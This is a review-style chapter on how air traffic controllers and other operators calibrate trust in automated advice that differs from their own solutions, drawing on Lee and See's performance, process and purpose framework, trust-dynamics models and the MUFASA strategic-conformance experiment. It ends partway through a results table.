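# Calibrating trust in automated advice that differs from the user's own approach

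## What it means to trust advice that differs from your own approach

People in many skilled jobs use automated aids that recommend a course of action but leave the decision to them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent several decades examining when people should follow such recommendations and when they actually do. Much of that work treats the aid as a source that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A narrower problem arises when the aid may well be right, but the user would have chosen a different answer or used a different method.

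For example, an air traffic controller may see two aircraft, A and B, flying level on converging paths that will bring them too close unless somebody acts. She would turn B so that it passes behind A, but an automated aid recommends slowing A instead. Both solutions are safe, but turning B lets A cross first, while slowing A lets B cross first. A controller who accepts the advice therefore has to revise her picture of how the traffic will unfold.

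In *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis on how air traffic controllers respond to automated advice, Westin (2017) describes a conflict between two aircraft of the same type and speed whose paths cross at right angles. Controllers can resolve it with turns alone in four ways: turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn B in front of A, or turn both slightly. They can also change speed or altitude. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right must give way, but controllers often turn one aircraft behind the other regardless of those rules, because the manoeuvre needs little monitoring afterwards. Others turn both aircraft slightly, which shares the burden more fairly. An algorithm could rank any of the four turns as optimal, depending on which criteria its designers chose and how they weighted them, so its advice can differ from a controller's choice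 without either being wrong.

### Differences in the answer and in the method

Westin separates the solution to a conflict (turn A behind B) from the reasoning that appears to lie behind it (turn A because A is slower). "Appears" matters here. The controller sees the recommendation and can only infer the method from it. The two can also match or differ independently. Suppose that the controller's own method is to pick whichever manoeuvre she will have to monitor least. Then there are four combinations:

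| Answer | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The aid ranks manoeuvres by how little monitoring they need and recommends turning B behind A. |
| Same | Different | The aid minimises fuel burn and recommends turning B behind A. |
| Different | Same | The aid ranks manoeuvres by monitoring, but its data on the aircraft's speeds put slowing A first. |
| Different | Different | The aid minimises departures from the planned routes and recommends slowing A, which keeps both aircraft on their tracks. |

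This section is mainly about advice that comes from a different method, usually with a different answer. A different method is easy to miss when the answer is the same, since a controller who reads "turn B behind A" has no reason to ask how the aid got there. She may find out only at a later conflict, when the aid recommends the manoeuvre that saves fuel and she would pick another. A different answer is easier to resolve when she and the aid share a method, because she can look for the data they differ on, much as she would with a colleague.

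There is some evidence that people respond to the two kinds of difference separately. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the personal values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them three chatbot advisors on eight everyday moral dilemmas. One advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. When asked which advisor they would want to consult, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. That preference disappeared when they had to pick an advisor for new tasks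 without seeing its reply first.

The result does not apply directly to air traffic control, because moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, the researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, and no advisor differed from the participant in both answer and rationale. The study does support the narrower point that people receiving advice distinguish a different answer from a different rationale, and that a different answer alone need not put them off.

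### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definitions researchers still use. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour of acting on what the aid recommends. A controller who accepts the advice to slow A is therefore relying on the aid, but does not necessarily trust it. Trust in this sense depends on both uncertainty and vulnerability. If the controller could verify at a glance that slowing A was safe, she would have little need of trust, and if a mistake had no consequences, she would not be vulnerable.

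Earlier researchers had defined trust in incompatible ways, as an expectation about how someone will behave, a willingness to be vulnerable to that behaviour, or the state of being at risk after one has acted. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour.

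Trust and acceptance should be kept apart because other factors also affect whether a controller accepts advice. A controller may trust the aid and still turn B because she has no time to use the aid or because using it takes more effort than it saves. She may also doubt the aid but accept its advice because she is busy with three other conflicts. A researcher who equated trust with acceptance would wrongly record distrust in the first case and trust in the second. The measure of trust would then also reflect workload and the controller's confidence in her own skill.

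Later evidence suggests that the gap is large. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both the attitude and the behaviour, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. (This is a comparison between people. It leaves open that any one controller relies more on an aid as her own trust in it grows.)

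In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They point out that users may report high trust in a system merely because it aligns with them. This is a serious problem for differing advice, because an aid that always told the controller to turn B behind A, as she would herself, might earn her trust without ever improving her decisions. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so it is less certain that the conclusion applies to trained professionals.

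### How reliance goes wrong, and how trust can fit the aid

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for the two ways users go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. (Their third term, abuse, is for designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it.) Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

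Disuse can come from experience with a system rather than from stubbornness. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause it, and that these arise when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one pair of aircraft in a thousand is in real conflict, and a detector catches nearly every conflict but also sounds for 1% of the safe pairs. It will produce about ten false alarms for each true one. A controller who stops attending to it has correctly learned that most of its alarms are false, but she will eventually miss a real conflict.

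The corresponding terms for a single piece of advice are over-reliance, which means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. The case of A and B involves neither, since both solutions are safe. But if turning B would put it in the path of a third aircraft that the controller has overlooked, rejecting the advice is under-reliance. If the aid has an outdated figure for A's speed, so that slowing A will not open a sufficient gap, accepting the advice is over-reliance. The recommendation could look the same on the screen in both situations.

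*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) brings out an ambiguity in "when it is wrong". One can judge reliance by its outcome, which is whether the aid was right this time, or as a strategy, which depends on whether the user could expect the aid to do better than she would have done alone. Suppose a controller follows an aid that has a much better record than her own when the two disagree, and the aid makes one of its rare errors. She has over-relied if judged by the outcome, but her strategy was sound. Outcomes are easier for an experimenter to score, but strategy is a fairer standard for the controller because she must decide before she knows the outcome.

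Misuse and disuse depend in part on how well trust matches what the aid can do. Lee and See describe this match with a graph that has the aid's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse. Calibration is how close a person's trust is to the diagonal.

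Resolution is how finely a person's trust reflects differences in an aid's capability. On the graph, it is shown by how much of the trust axis corresponds to a given stretch of the capability axis. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, so the aid could get much better or worse and the person's trust would hardly change.

A controller's trust has high functional specificity when she trusts each function or mode of the aid according to what it can do, rather than having one level of trust for the whole system. It has high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the aid's capability, including those caused by a change of situation.

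Trust can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose an aid's recommendations are sound in 95% of conflicts between aircraft in level flight and in 65% of conflicts where one of them is climbing, and that the two types are equally common. A controller who expects it to be right about 80% of the time in either situation is correct on average, but she will distrust its advice about A and B while both are flying level and overtrust it when one of them begins to climb. The example expresses trust as a percentage, which makes the graph seem a little easier to apply than it is. Experimenters often measure trust with rating scales, and a score of five out of seven has no obvious place on an axis of capability, so the diagonal is more useful for thinking about trust than for measuring it.

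### Why differing advice is the hard case

When the controller and the aid reach the same answer, the outcome for the aircraft is the same whichever one she relies on. Following the aid's recommendations can therefore help or hurt only when the answers differ.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. They define a person's level of reliance, γ, as a conditional probability:

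γ = Pr[final decision = aid's recommendation | aid's recommendation ≠ person's own]

γ is undefined when the recommendations coincide. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also considers only cases where they differ, which leaves four outcomes for a decision with one correct answer. If the user was right and the aid wrong, she can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or switch to the aid's (over-reliance). If she was wrong and the aid right, she can switch (correct reliance on the aid) or keep her answer (incorrect self-reliance).

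Suppose the controller and the aid agree on 80 of 100 conflicts. Of the other 20, the aid has the better solution in 12 and the controller in 5, and 3 are toss-ups like A and B. If she always keeps her own answer, she gains nothing from the aid. If she always follows the aid, she gains in 12 conflicts and loses in 5, a net improvement of 7. If she can tell which solution is better and accepts only the aid's 12 better ones, her net improvement is 12 and her γ is 0.6. If she instead accepts the advice in 12 of the 20 conflicts at random, her γ is still 0.6, but her net improvement averages only about 4, less than if she always followed the aid.

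Guo and colleagues separate these two sources of loss. Reliance loss comes from accepting the aid's recommendations too often or too seldom overall, while discrimination loss comes from accepting them in the wrong cases. In the random example, if the display held enough information to tell the cases apart, the whole shortfall is discrimination loss, and urging the controller to trust the aid more or less would not address it. The two losses roughly correspond to different properties of trust. Good calibration helps users decide how often to accept recommendations, while resolution and specificity help them decide which ones to accept.

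Some scoring methods include cases where the user and the aid agree. Raees and Papangelis describe an older, still common method that counts a user as over-reliant if she was wrong, received the same wrong advice and kept her answer. That seems mistaken as a measure of how the aid affected the decision, since she would have made the same error alone. Agreement can still do harm if it makes people less careful. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreeing with a system's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less, and a controller who might have rechecked her plan may let it stand because the screen shows the same plan. So the claim that agreement changes nothing is true of the choice between two answers, but less clearly true of the care people take in reaching them.

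In practice, it can also be hard to tell whether advice differs from the user's own answer, because somebody has to know what that answer is. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice and could then revise it. Working controllers seldom get to do this. Westin timed the advice in his simulations to appear before controllers had solved the conflict, reasoning that advice after the decision would be redundant. In such a setting, the controller may never quite form the thought "turn B behind A", and the advice can then only be compared with what she would have done.

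She then has less to go on when judging the advice to slow A than when judging her own solution. She has turned one aircraft behind another many times and can see fairly quickly whether it will work. To check the speed change, she must estimate how soon A will slow down and how much room that will give B. Westin notes that a single optimised recommendation can hide the calculation behind it and leave the controller with a solution she cannot easily evaluate. If she cannot check the advice in time, she has to rely on what she knows about the aid: what it has done before, how it works and why its designers built it. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose.

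## Performance, process and purpose as grounds for trust

The three grounds come from theories of how people trust one another. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) explains how Muir adapted two of these theories to machines in 1987. From Barber's work on trust in society, Muir took three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently, and that they will honour a duty to put other people's interests before their own. From work by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) on close relationships, she took the idea that trust begins with the predictability of a partner's acts, moves on to the dependability of the partner's character, and ends in faith in the partner's motives, which goes beyond the available evidence.

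Muir combined the two lists, so that each expectation could rest on acts, dispositions or motives. For example, a controller might think an aid is competent because its recommendations have been consistently sound, because she regards it as dependable, or because she believes it will stay dependable in conflicts unlike any she has seen.

Muir also wrote trust as a sum, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, reproduce:

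trust = expected persistence + expected competence + expected responsibility

She proposed a regression that included the products of the three terms as well as their sum, because she did not think that simple addition was necessarily right. The choice matters for advice from an unfamiliar source, since great competence can make up for doubts about responsibility if the terms are added, but serious doubt about either one keeps trust low if they are multiplied, however good the other is.

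In 1992, Lee and Moray named the three grounds performance, process and purpose. These correspond to Muir's predictability, dependability and faith. Lee and Moray also borrowed a questionnaire from experiments that Muir and Moray published later, in 1996. Lee and See then compared the scheme with fourteen earlier accounts of trust, most of them about trust between people, and found they could sort the components of each under the same three headings.

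### What each ground covers

Performance is what the aid does now and has done in the past, including how reliable it is and how well it can achieve the user's goals. A controller learns about it by watching how recommendations turn out and from other people. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect.

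Process is how the aid works. Lee and See define it as the degree to which the aid's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. Users can learn how the aid works from training, documentation and displays. A user with none of these must guess at the algorithm from its output.

Purpose covers why the designers built the aid and whether people use it as intended. If the designers meant the conflict-resolution aid for aircraft in level flight, a controller who uses it for climbing aircraft has less reason of this kind to trust it, even if it happens to work.

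The best-known parallel comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who name ability, integrity and benevolence as the qualities that make a person trustworthy. Ability corresponds to performance, integrity to process, and benevolence to purpose.

| Ground | Concerns | Counterpart in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | What could inform a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the aid does | Ability: the skills that let someone have an effect in a domain | How earlier recommendations turned out, for her or for colleagues |
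| Process | How it does it | Integrity: keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable | Training on the algorithm, a display of its reasoning, patterns in its advice |
| Purpose | Why it exists | Benevolence: motives that align with those of the trusting person | A statement of what the aid is for and which traffic it is meant to handle |

Field evidence supports the equivalent grounds for trust in people. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees for 14 months, during which the organisation introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. Trust in top management rose, and employees' perceptions of management's ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the increase.

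The match between the grounds for trusting people and those for trusting machines is looser than the table suggests. Integrity depends on what the trusting person finds acceptable, and she may find an algorithm unacceptable even if it suits its task. For example, an aid might keep all traffic safely apart but always slow the same airline's aircraft, which a controller might consider unfair. Benevolence is even harder to apply to machines, because automation has no intentions. Lee and See respond that automation embodies its designers' intentions, so a controller who asks about its purpose is really asking what the designers intended.

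Process also combines understanding with apparent capability, since Lee and See expect operators to trust automation if its algorithms are understandable and seem capable of achieving the operators' goals. When advice is unfamiliar, an algorithm may be capable even if the operator does not understand it. A controller who cannot understand the advice to slow A therefore does not yet have evidence that the method behind it is poor.

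### How people infer one ground from another

People seldom have full information about all three grounds, and Lee and See argue that they infer the rest. A controller who has seen the aid keep many pairs of aircraft apart may reason from performance to process and conclude that its algorithm handles closing speeds properly. If she then learns that the algorithm ranks manoeuvres by fuel burn, she may reason from process to purpose and conclude that its designers wanted to save airlines money. In the other direction, a controller who knows that the designers wanted to reduce monitoring will expect the algorithm to favour manoeuvres that need little attention, and will then expect its recommendations to hold up without later correction.

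She needs such inferences because a record covers only past cases. Two hundred sound recommendations for aircraft in level flight do not by themselves show what the aid will do when one aircraft is climbing. To apply the record to that case, she has to assume that the aid will use the same method and that the method suits climbing aircraft too. These are beliefs about process, even if she formed them entirely by watching performance.

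The step from performance to process is weak when several methods would have produced the same record, as when minimising monitoring and minimising fuel burn both lead to turning B behind A. The step from purpose to process is also uncertain, since designers can want the right thing and write a poor algorithm. (Both steps are weaker again for learned systems, whose methods nobody wrote down.)

Lee and See describe two ways in which the inferences can fail. The first, which they call poor correspondence, occurs when an inference does not fit what the person observes, as when a controller who believes that the aid reduces monitoring finds herself correcting its solutions. The second, poor coherence, occurs when the grounds do not fit each other. In their example, from research on managers, trust suffers particularly badly when a manager's actions contradict the intentions the manager has conveyed.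 This may be partly because people use each ground to predict what the other person will do next. When a manager's stated intentions and actions conflict, an employee does not know which to predict from, and may reasonably lower her confidence in both.

Strength on one ground does not reliably make up for weakness on another. Lee and See cite research showing that organisations may fail to build trust by enforcing procedures if people's real concern is with values. Similarly, more evidence that slowing A is safe will do little to reassure a controller who suspects that the aid puts fuel savings ahead of her workload.

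Trust that rests on a single ground is also fragile. If a controller trusts the aid only for its record, one bad recommendation weakens her only reason for trusting it. If she also knows how it calculates, she may see that it had an outdated speed for A, and limit her distrust to conflicts where the speed data are old. Research on close relationships similarly suggests that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable behaviour alone. But purpose alone is not a safe basis for trust either. A controller who trusts an aid because it belongs to a certified class of equipment may lose that trust abruptly in an abnormal situation, when the certificate's assurances no longer apply.

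### Whether trust develops in a fixed order

Rempel and colleagues thought that trust between people develops from predictability to dependability to faith, and Muir expected trust in machines to develop the same way. But when she and Moray tested this with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, the best predictor of overall trust was faith at first, then dependability, and finally predictability.

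Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had any record of its behaviour to judge. On this view, the grounds for trust are kinds of information rather than stages, and people draw on whichever kind they have.

More recent work casts doubt on the order Muir and Moray found. Jieun Lee reprogrammed the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, then ran a driving simulator study and a second pasteurisation study with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports a replication in which faith was not the best predictor.

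This is weak evidence that process matters most. Muir defined dependability, the counterpart of process, as how far operators can rely on the machine as a whole, and someone can judge a machine dependable without knowing how it works. Among the engineering students, faith predicted trust best when they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. This result comes closer to a test of understanding and fits the idea that people infer purpose from process, but an association among a small group of students is thin support.

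### When a good record meets an unfamiliar method

Suppose the aid has recommended solutions to 200 conflicts in the controller's sector, and nearly all have worked. She would still turn B behind A, and she does not see why the aid recommends slowing A. The aid's performance gives her a reason to accept the advice, but its process gives her no reason to accept it and may give her a reason to reject it.

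A user who simply does not know how the aid reached its answer is missing one ground for trust, but her grounds do not conflict. Her trust is then fragile because it rests mainly on performance. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) makes the general point that without an explanation, a person can judge a system only by its performance.

If she instead takes the strange recommendation as a sign that the algorithm is unsound, the grounds do contradict each other, and the framework predicts that her trust will fall. This may happen even though the aid has made no mistake. Her evidence against the process is that it differs from her own method, which is good evidence only to the extent that her method is the right standard. The record is evidence about outcomes. It ought to count for more if the 200 conflicts resembled this one, and for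 less if she and the aid agreed on most of them.

Learning the aid's purpose could resolve the tension. If she is told that the designers wanted to keep aircraft on their planned routes, slowing A makes sense because neither aircraft has to turn, and the three grounds become consistent. But she also learns that the aid was designed for a goal she did not have, and trust, as defined earlier, concerns *her* goals. She may become more confident in the algorithm but less confident in its purpose. Lee and See's framework can be used to identify this trade-off but not to settle it, because they give no rule for weighing the grounds against each other.

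### The pasteurisation plant experiments

In 1992, Lee and Moray studied how trust changes by having people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

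Lee and Moray modelled these ratings with an equation that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give in this form:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t. P is the plant's performance, which Lee and Moray measured as output divided by input, and F records whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the φ terms set how strongly earlier trials affect trust, and a(t) is random noise. Trust therefore depends on its previous level and on performance and faults in the current and previous trials.

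The first term carries part of the previous trial's trust into the current one. For example, if φ₁ is 0.6, a fault lowers trust by 3 points and nothing else goes wrong, trust will be 1.8 points below its earlier course after one more trial, about 1.1 points below after two and about 0.6 after three. The values 0.6 and 3 are invented, and the example ignores the other carry-over terms. The effect of a single fault fades in this way, but a persistent fault keeps lowering trust. Lee and See report that with lasting faults, trust declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

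The model has a separate term for faults, so two trials with the same output can leave different levels of trust if a fault occurred in one of them. This term would be unnecessary if operators cared only about results, because P already captures the juice a fault wastes. According to Lee and See, participants rated performance, process and purpose separately, and changes in the plant's output explained more of the variation in performance ratings than in the other two. Faults had their largest effect on process ratings, so operators apparently took a fault as information about how the controller worked as well as about how much juice it produced.

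This suggests that users could lose trust in unfamiliar advice without a bad outcome. If the controller sees the recommendation to slow A as a malfunction, she may trust the system less, as she would after a real fault, even when the aircraft pass safely. The pasteurisation experiments did not test this, because their faults were real failures.

A fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently, so their trust showed the functional specificity described in the previous section. A human controller who distrusts the aid's speed changes might likewise keep trusting its turns, as long as she sees them as separate functions.

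Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues criticise the equation because it does not explain why trust should be a linear combination of these quantities and applies only where performance and faults have clear measures. Air traffic advice is harder to score than juice production, and P barely differs between the two solutions when both are safe.

The equation also leaves out what the operator would have done alone, which Yang and colleagues found affects trust. They asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants chose, saw the suggestion of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, chose again and learned whether their final answer was correct. Over 40 trials, the aid's errors changed trust more than its successes did. A success raised trust more if the participant had first chosen wrongly, and an error lowered it somewhat more if the participant had first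 chosen correctly, although the second effect was marginal. With only two pictures to choose from, these were the trials on which the person and the aid disagreed. Disagreements therefore seem to affect trust more than agreements do, at least when people find out who was right. A controller often doesn't find out, because if she turns aircraft B and the two aircraft pass safely, she never sees what slowing aircraft A would have done.

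### Self-confidence as the counterweight

Whether an operator uses an automated aid depends on her confidence in doing the job herself as well as her trust in the aid. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that operators tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence in manual control, and to take over when the reverse was true.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992), a dissertation, reports the underlying experiments in four studies with the plant. A time-series model using trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. A further experiment reproduced the result under different fault conditions, and the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. The percentages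 are high for a model of human behaviour, but models of this type also use earlier trials to predict later ones, so part of the fit may come from operators repeating what they did before.

Suppose a controller rates her trust in the aid at 7 out of 10 and her confidence in her own solutions at 8. Trust minus self-confidence is −1, so she turns B behind A. An hour later the sector is much busier, and her self-confidence has fallen to 5 while her trust is still 7. The difference is now +2, so she accepts the advice to slow A.

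Two controllers who trust an aid equally will use it differently if one is more confident in her own skill. This helps explain why Patton and Wickens found a low correlation between trust and dependence across people.

Self-confidence, like trust, can be miscalibrated. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system, although the system's performance derived from their own behaviour and was exactly as good. They also cite a study in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. A controller is likely to be most confident in the manoeuvres she has used most often, so she is likely to resist an aid most when it recommends an alternative to one of them. Better information about the aid will not correct her choice if she misjudges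 her own ability.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled how an operator's preference for automation, defined as her trust minus her self-confidence, changes over time. Trust moves gradually towards her belief about what the automation can do, and self-confidence towards her belief about her own manual ability. She switches to automatic control when her preference rises above a threshold and back to manual when it falls below the negative of that threshold, so a change of sign alone does not make her switch.

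With a threshold of 1.5, the controller in the example would still switch to the aid at +2. If traffic then eased and her self-confidence returned to 8, the difference would be −1 and she would stay with the aid, even though she had earlier worked alone at −1. So the same ratings can accompany different behaviour, depending on what came before. This inertia probably suits a pump that runs in one mode for minutes at a time better than it suits advice that a controller accepts or rejects conflict by conflict.

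The model also shows how distrust can sustain itself. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe at any time from automation that they can observe only while using it. Controllers can see how well a radar works even when they do not act on its information, but someone can judge a photocopier's sorting function only by using it. The operator's belief moves towards the automation's true capability while she can observe it, and drifts back to where it started when she cannot.

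A controller who rejects a conflict-resolution recommendation has seen the advice but does not see what its result would have been. She can keep learning how the aid's solutions differ from hers without learning whether they are any good. Lee and See note that small differences in initial trust can grow in this way, as one operator uses the automation and comes to trust it while another stays with manual control and never gets the chance. Operators may still pay attention to automation whose advice they reject. In the last of the dissertation's four experiments, they monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

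### Later revisions of the model

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with factors such as culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, perceived risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Part of it forms before use, from reputation and experience with similar technology, and part changes during use.

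This scheme complements performance, process and purpose, which describe what a person might know about an aid and so belong mostly to learned trust. The other layers explain why two controllers with the same knowledge may trust the aid differently, or why one controller trusts it less on a stormy afternoon. Lee and Moray weighed self-confidence against trust, whereas Hoff and Bashir treat it as an influence on trust, so researchers who follow Hoff and Bashir may classify it differently.

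Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note, as part of the learned layer, that operators judge automation more harshly for failing on easy tasks than on difficult ones. "Easy" will usually mean easy for the operator. An aid that works differently from her may fail on conflicts she finds simple and succeed on some she finds hard. She could then trust it less than an aid with the same error rate whose mistakes resemble her own.

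Chiou and Lee propose a larger change. They describe a relationship in which the person and the machine respond to each other, and they make cooperation rather than reliance the outcome of interest. Earlier models treat trust as one-way, with a person gathering information about a machine and deciding whether to rely on it. For the controller, the focus would be how she and the aid adjust to each other over many conflicts, rather than whether she accepts the advice to slow A. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, the theory remains conceptual and few researchers have tried to build models from it.

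### Measuring the grounds separately

Testing any of these claims requires a measure of trust, and the two scales that human factors researchers often use measure different things. Jian and colleagues (2000) derived their 12 items empirically, by asking people to produce and compare words related to trust and distrust. Chancey and colleagues (2017) started from theory. They took an earlier questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor and assigned its items on reliability to performance, those on understandability to process and those on faith to purpose.

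Among 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments, scores on the Chancey and Jian scales were only weakly related. The Chancey items separated into performance, process and purpose, as the theory predicts, while the Jian items separated into trust and distrust. The Jian trust items had small to medium associations with all three grounds, but the distrust items predicted none of them. The participants were all students using similar alerting systems, so the figures might differ for professionals or for aids that recommend actions.

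An experimenter who adopts Lee and See's theory but uses the Jian scale therefore cannot tell which ground for trust has changed. If a new algorithm gives better recommendations by a less familiar method, controllers' trust in its performance might rise while their trust in its process falls, and a single score could stay the same. Reverse-scoring the distrust items to get one total makes this worse because it treats distrust as simply low trust, although a controller can be confident in an aid's record and still be wary of it.

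Even scales that measure the grounds separately can place the same quality under different ones. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) places predictability under performance, as Lee and See's definition does, whereas Körber's questionnaire, as described in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, places it under process. The choice makes little difference when an aid behaves as its user expects. But a controller may be confident that the aid's next solution will work and have no idea what it will be. The questionnaire used then determines whether her answer on predictability lowers the score for performance or for process.

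Some evidence suggests that scoring performance, process and purpose separately is useful. In one of the four simulator experiments, a more demanding tracking task lowered ratings of an alerting system's performance and process but left ratings of its purpose unchanged. Chancey and colleagues also found that false alarms affected whether people complied with alerts through performance, then process, then purpose, which is the order in which an operator would infer one from another. The ratings are consistent with that order, but this kind of analysis cannot show that people reasoned in it.

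## How acceptance changes when advice matches the user's own method

The pasteurisation and alerting experiments varied how well automation worked, but not how closely its solutions resembled the operator's own. Researchers in air traffic control took up that question because controllers had rejected several aids for detecting and resolving conflicts. Controllers also used other aids in ways their designers did not intend. The usual explanations are technical problems with the algorithms, some of which predicted conflicts inaccurately while others raised too many false alarms.

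Another cause, Westin suggests, is that the aids solved conflicts differently from the people using them. He cites a study of the User Request Evaluation Tool, a conflict detection aid. The study concluded that controllers rejected the tool in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed conflicts. They felt its advice often came too late, after they had spotted the conflict themselves, and they used the tool mainly to amend routes and to replace the strips they used to track flights. In more recent simulations of another aid, controllers felt the automation was sometimes fighting them over how to solve a conflict.

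One response is to build an aid around controllers' own rules of thumb. The Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA) drew on a library of strategies collected from controllers and offered a ranked list of about four solutions that most of them would find reasonable. Controllers in small trials liked it overall, but they sometimes doubted that a solution would work, and they spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Preferences also varied by place, so an aid that suits most controllers can still suggest solutions that a particular controller wouldn't choose. Controllers in Lisbon favoured turns, while those in Malmö favoured changes of altitude.

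Westin defines strategic conformance as the degree to which an aid's solution and apparent reasoning match those of the individual user. The same aid can be conformal for one controller and nonconformal for another. He expects conformance to matter most when an aid is new, because familiar solutions might persuade controllers to use it before they have had much chance to build trust in it.

### The MUFASA experiment

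Testing this directly required an aid that solved conflicts exactly as a particular controller would, but nobody had such an algorithm. Researchers in MUFASA, a project within the European programme to modernise air traffic management, instead recorded controllers' solutions and later played them back as the aid's advice. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gives an early account of the experiment, and Westin's thesis describes it in detail.

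Sixteen professional air traffic controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve handled aircraft between airports (en-route control), three were finishing their training for that role, and one worked in a tower. They averaged two and a half years of experience.

In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts without advice in 16 two-minute scenarios, which were four versions each of four basic scenarios. To make the versions look like different sectors, the researchers rotated the traffic and renamed the entry and exit points, but the same two aircraft still met at the same angle. Each scenario contained one designed conflict, with other traffic as a distraction. All the aircraft had to stay at the same altitude, so controllers could change only heading and speed.

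Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recordings into recommendations. They compared solutions by which aircraft the controller had changed, whether she had changed its heading, speed or both, and in which direction. A conformal recommendation repeated the controller's own solution to the conflict, while a nonconformal one repeated a colleague's solution that also worked but changed the other aircraft, or changed the same aircraft differently. For example, if a controller had turned aircraft B behind aircraft A, advice to do the same would be conformal, and advice to slow A, as a colleague had done, would be nonconformal.

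In the fourth week, the same controllers repeated the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. Each recommendation appeared with a beep, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. In one setting the advice took effect only if the controller accepted it, and in the other it took effect unless the controller rejected it. The setting made no detectable difference, probably because controllers seldom let the time run out, so the researchers merged the two. In later interviews, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

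The controllers' decisions to accept or reject advice may reflect their preferences more than their trust in the aid, because they faced little of the uncertainty and vulnerability that make trust necessary. The display drew a ring around the aircraft and coloured the headings that would lead to a conflict, so a controller could see whether a recommended turn pointed into clear airspace. The researchers also told the controllers that every recommendation would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

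### How often controllers accepted the advice

Each controller received 32 recommendations, one in each of the 16 scenarios in two separate simulations. Half of the 512 total recommendations were conformal. The controllers accepted 337 of the 512, or 65.8%.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | High complexity | Low complexity |
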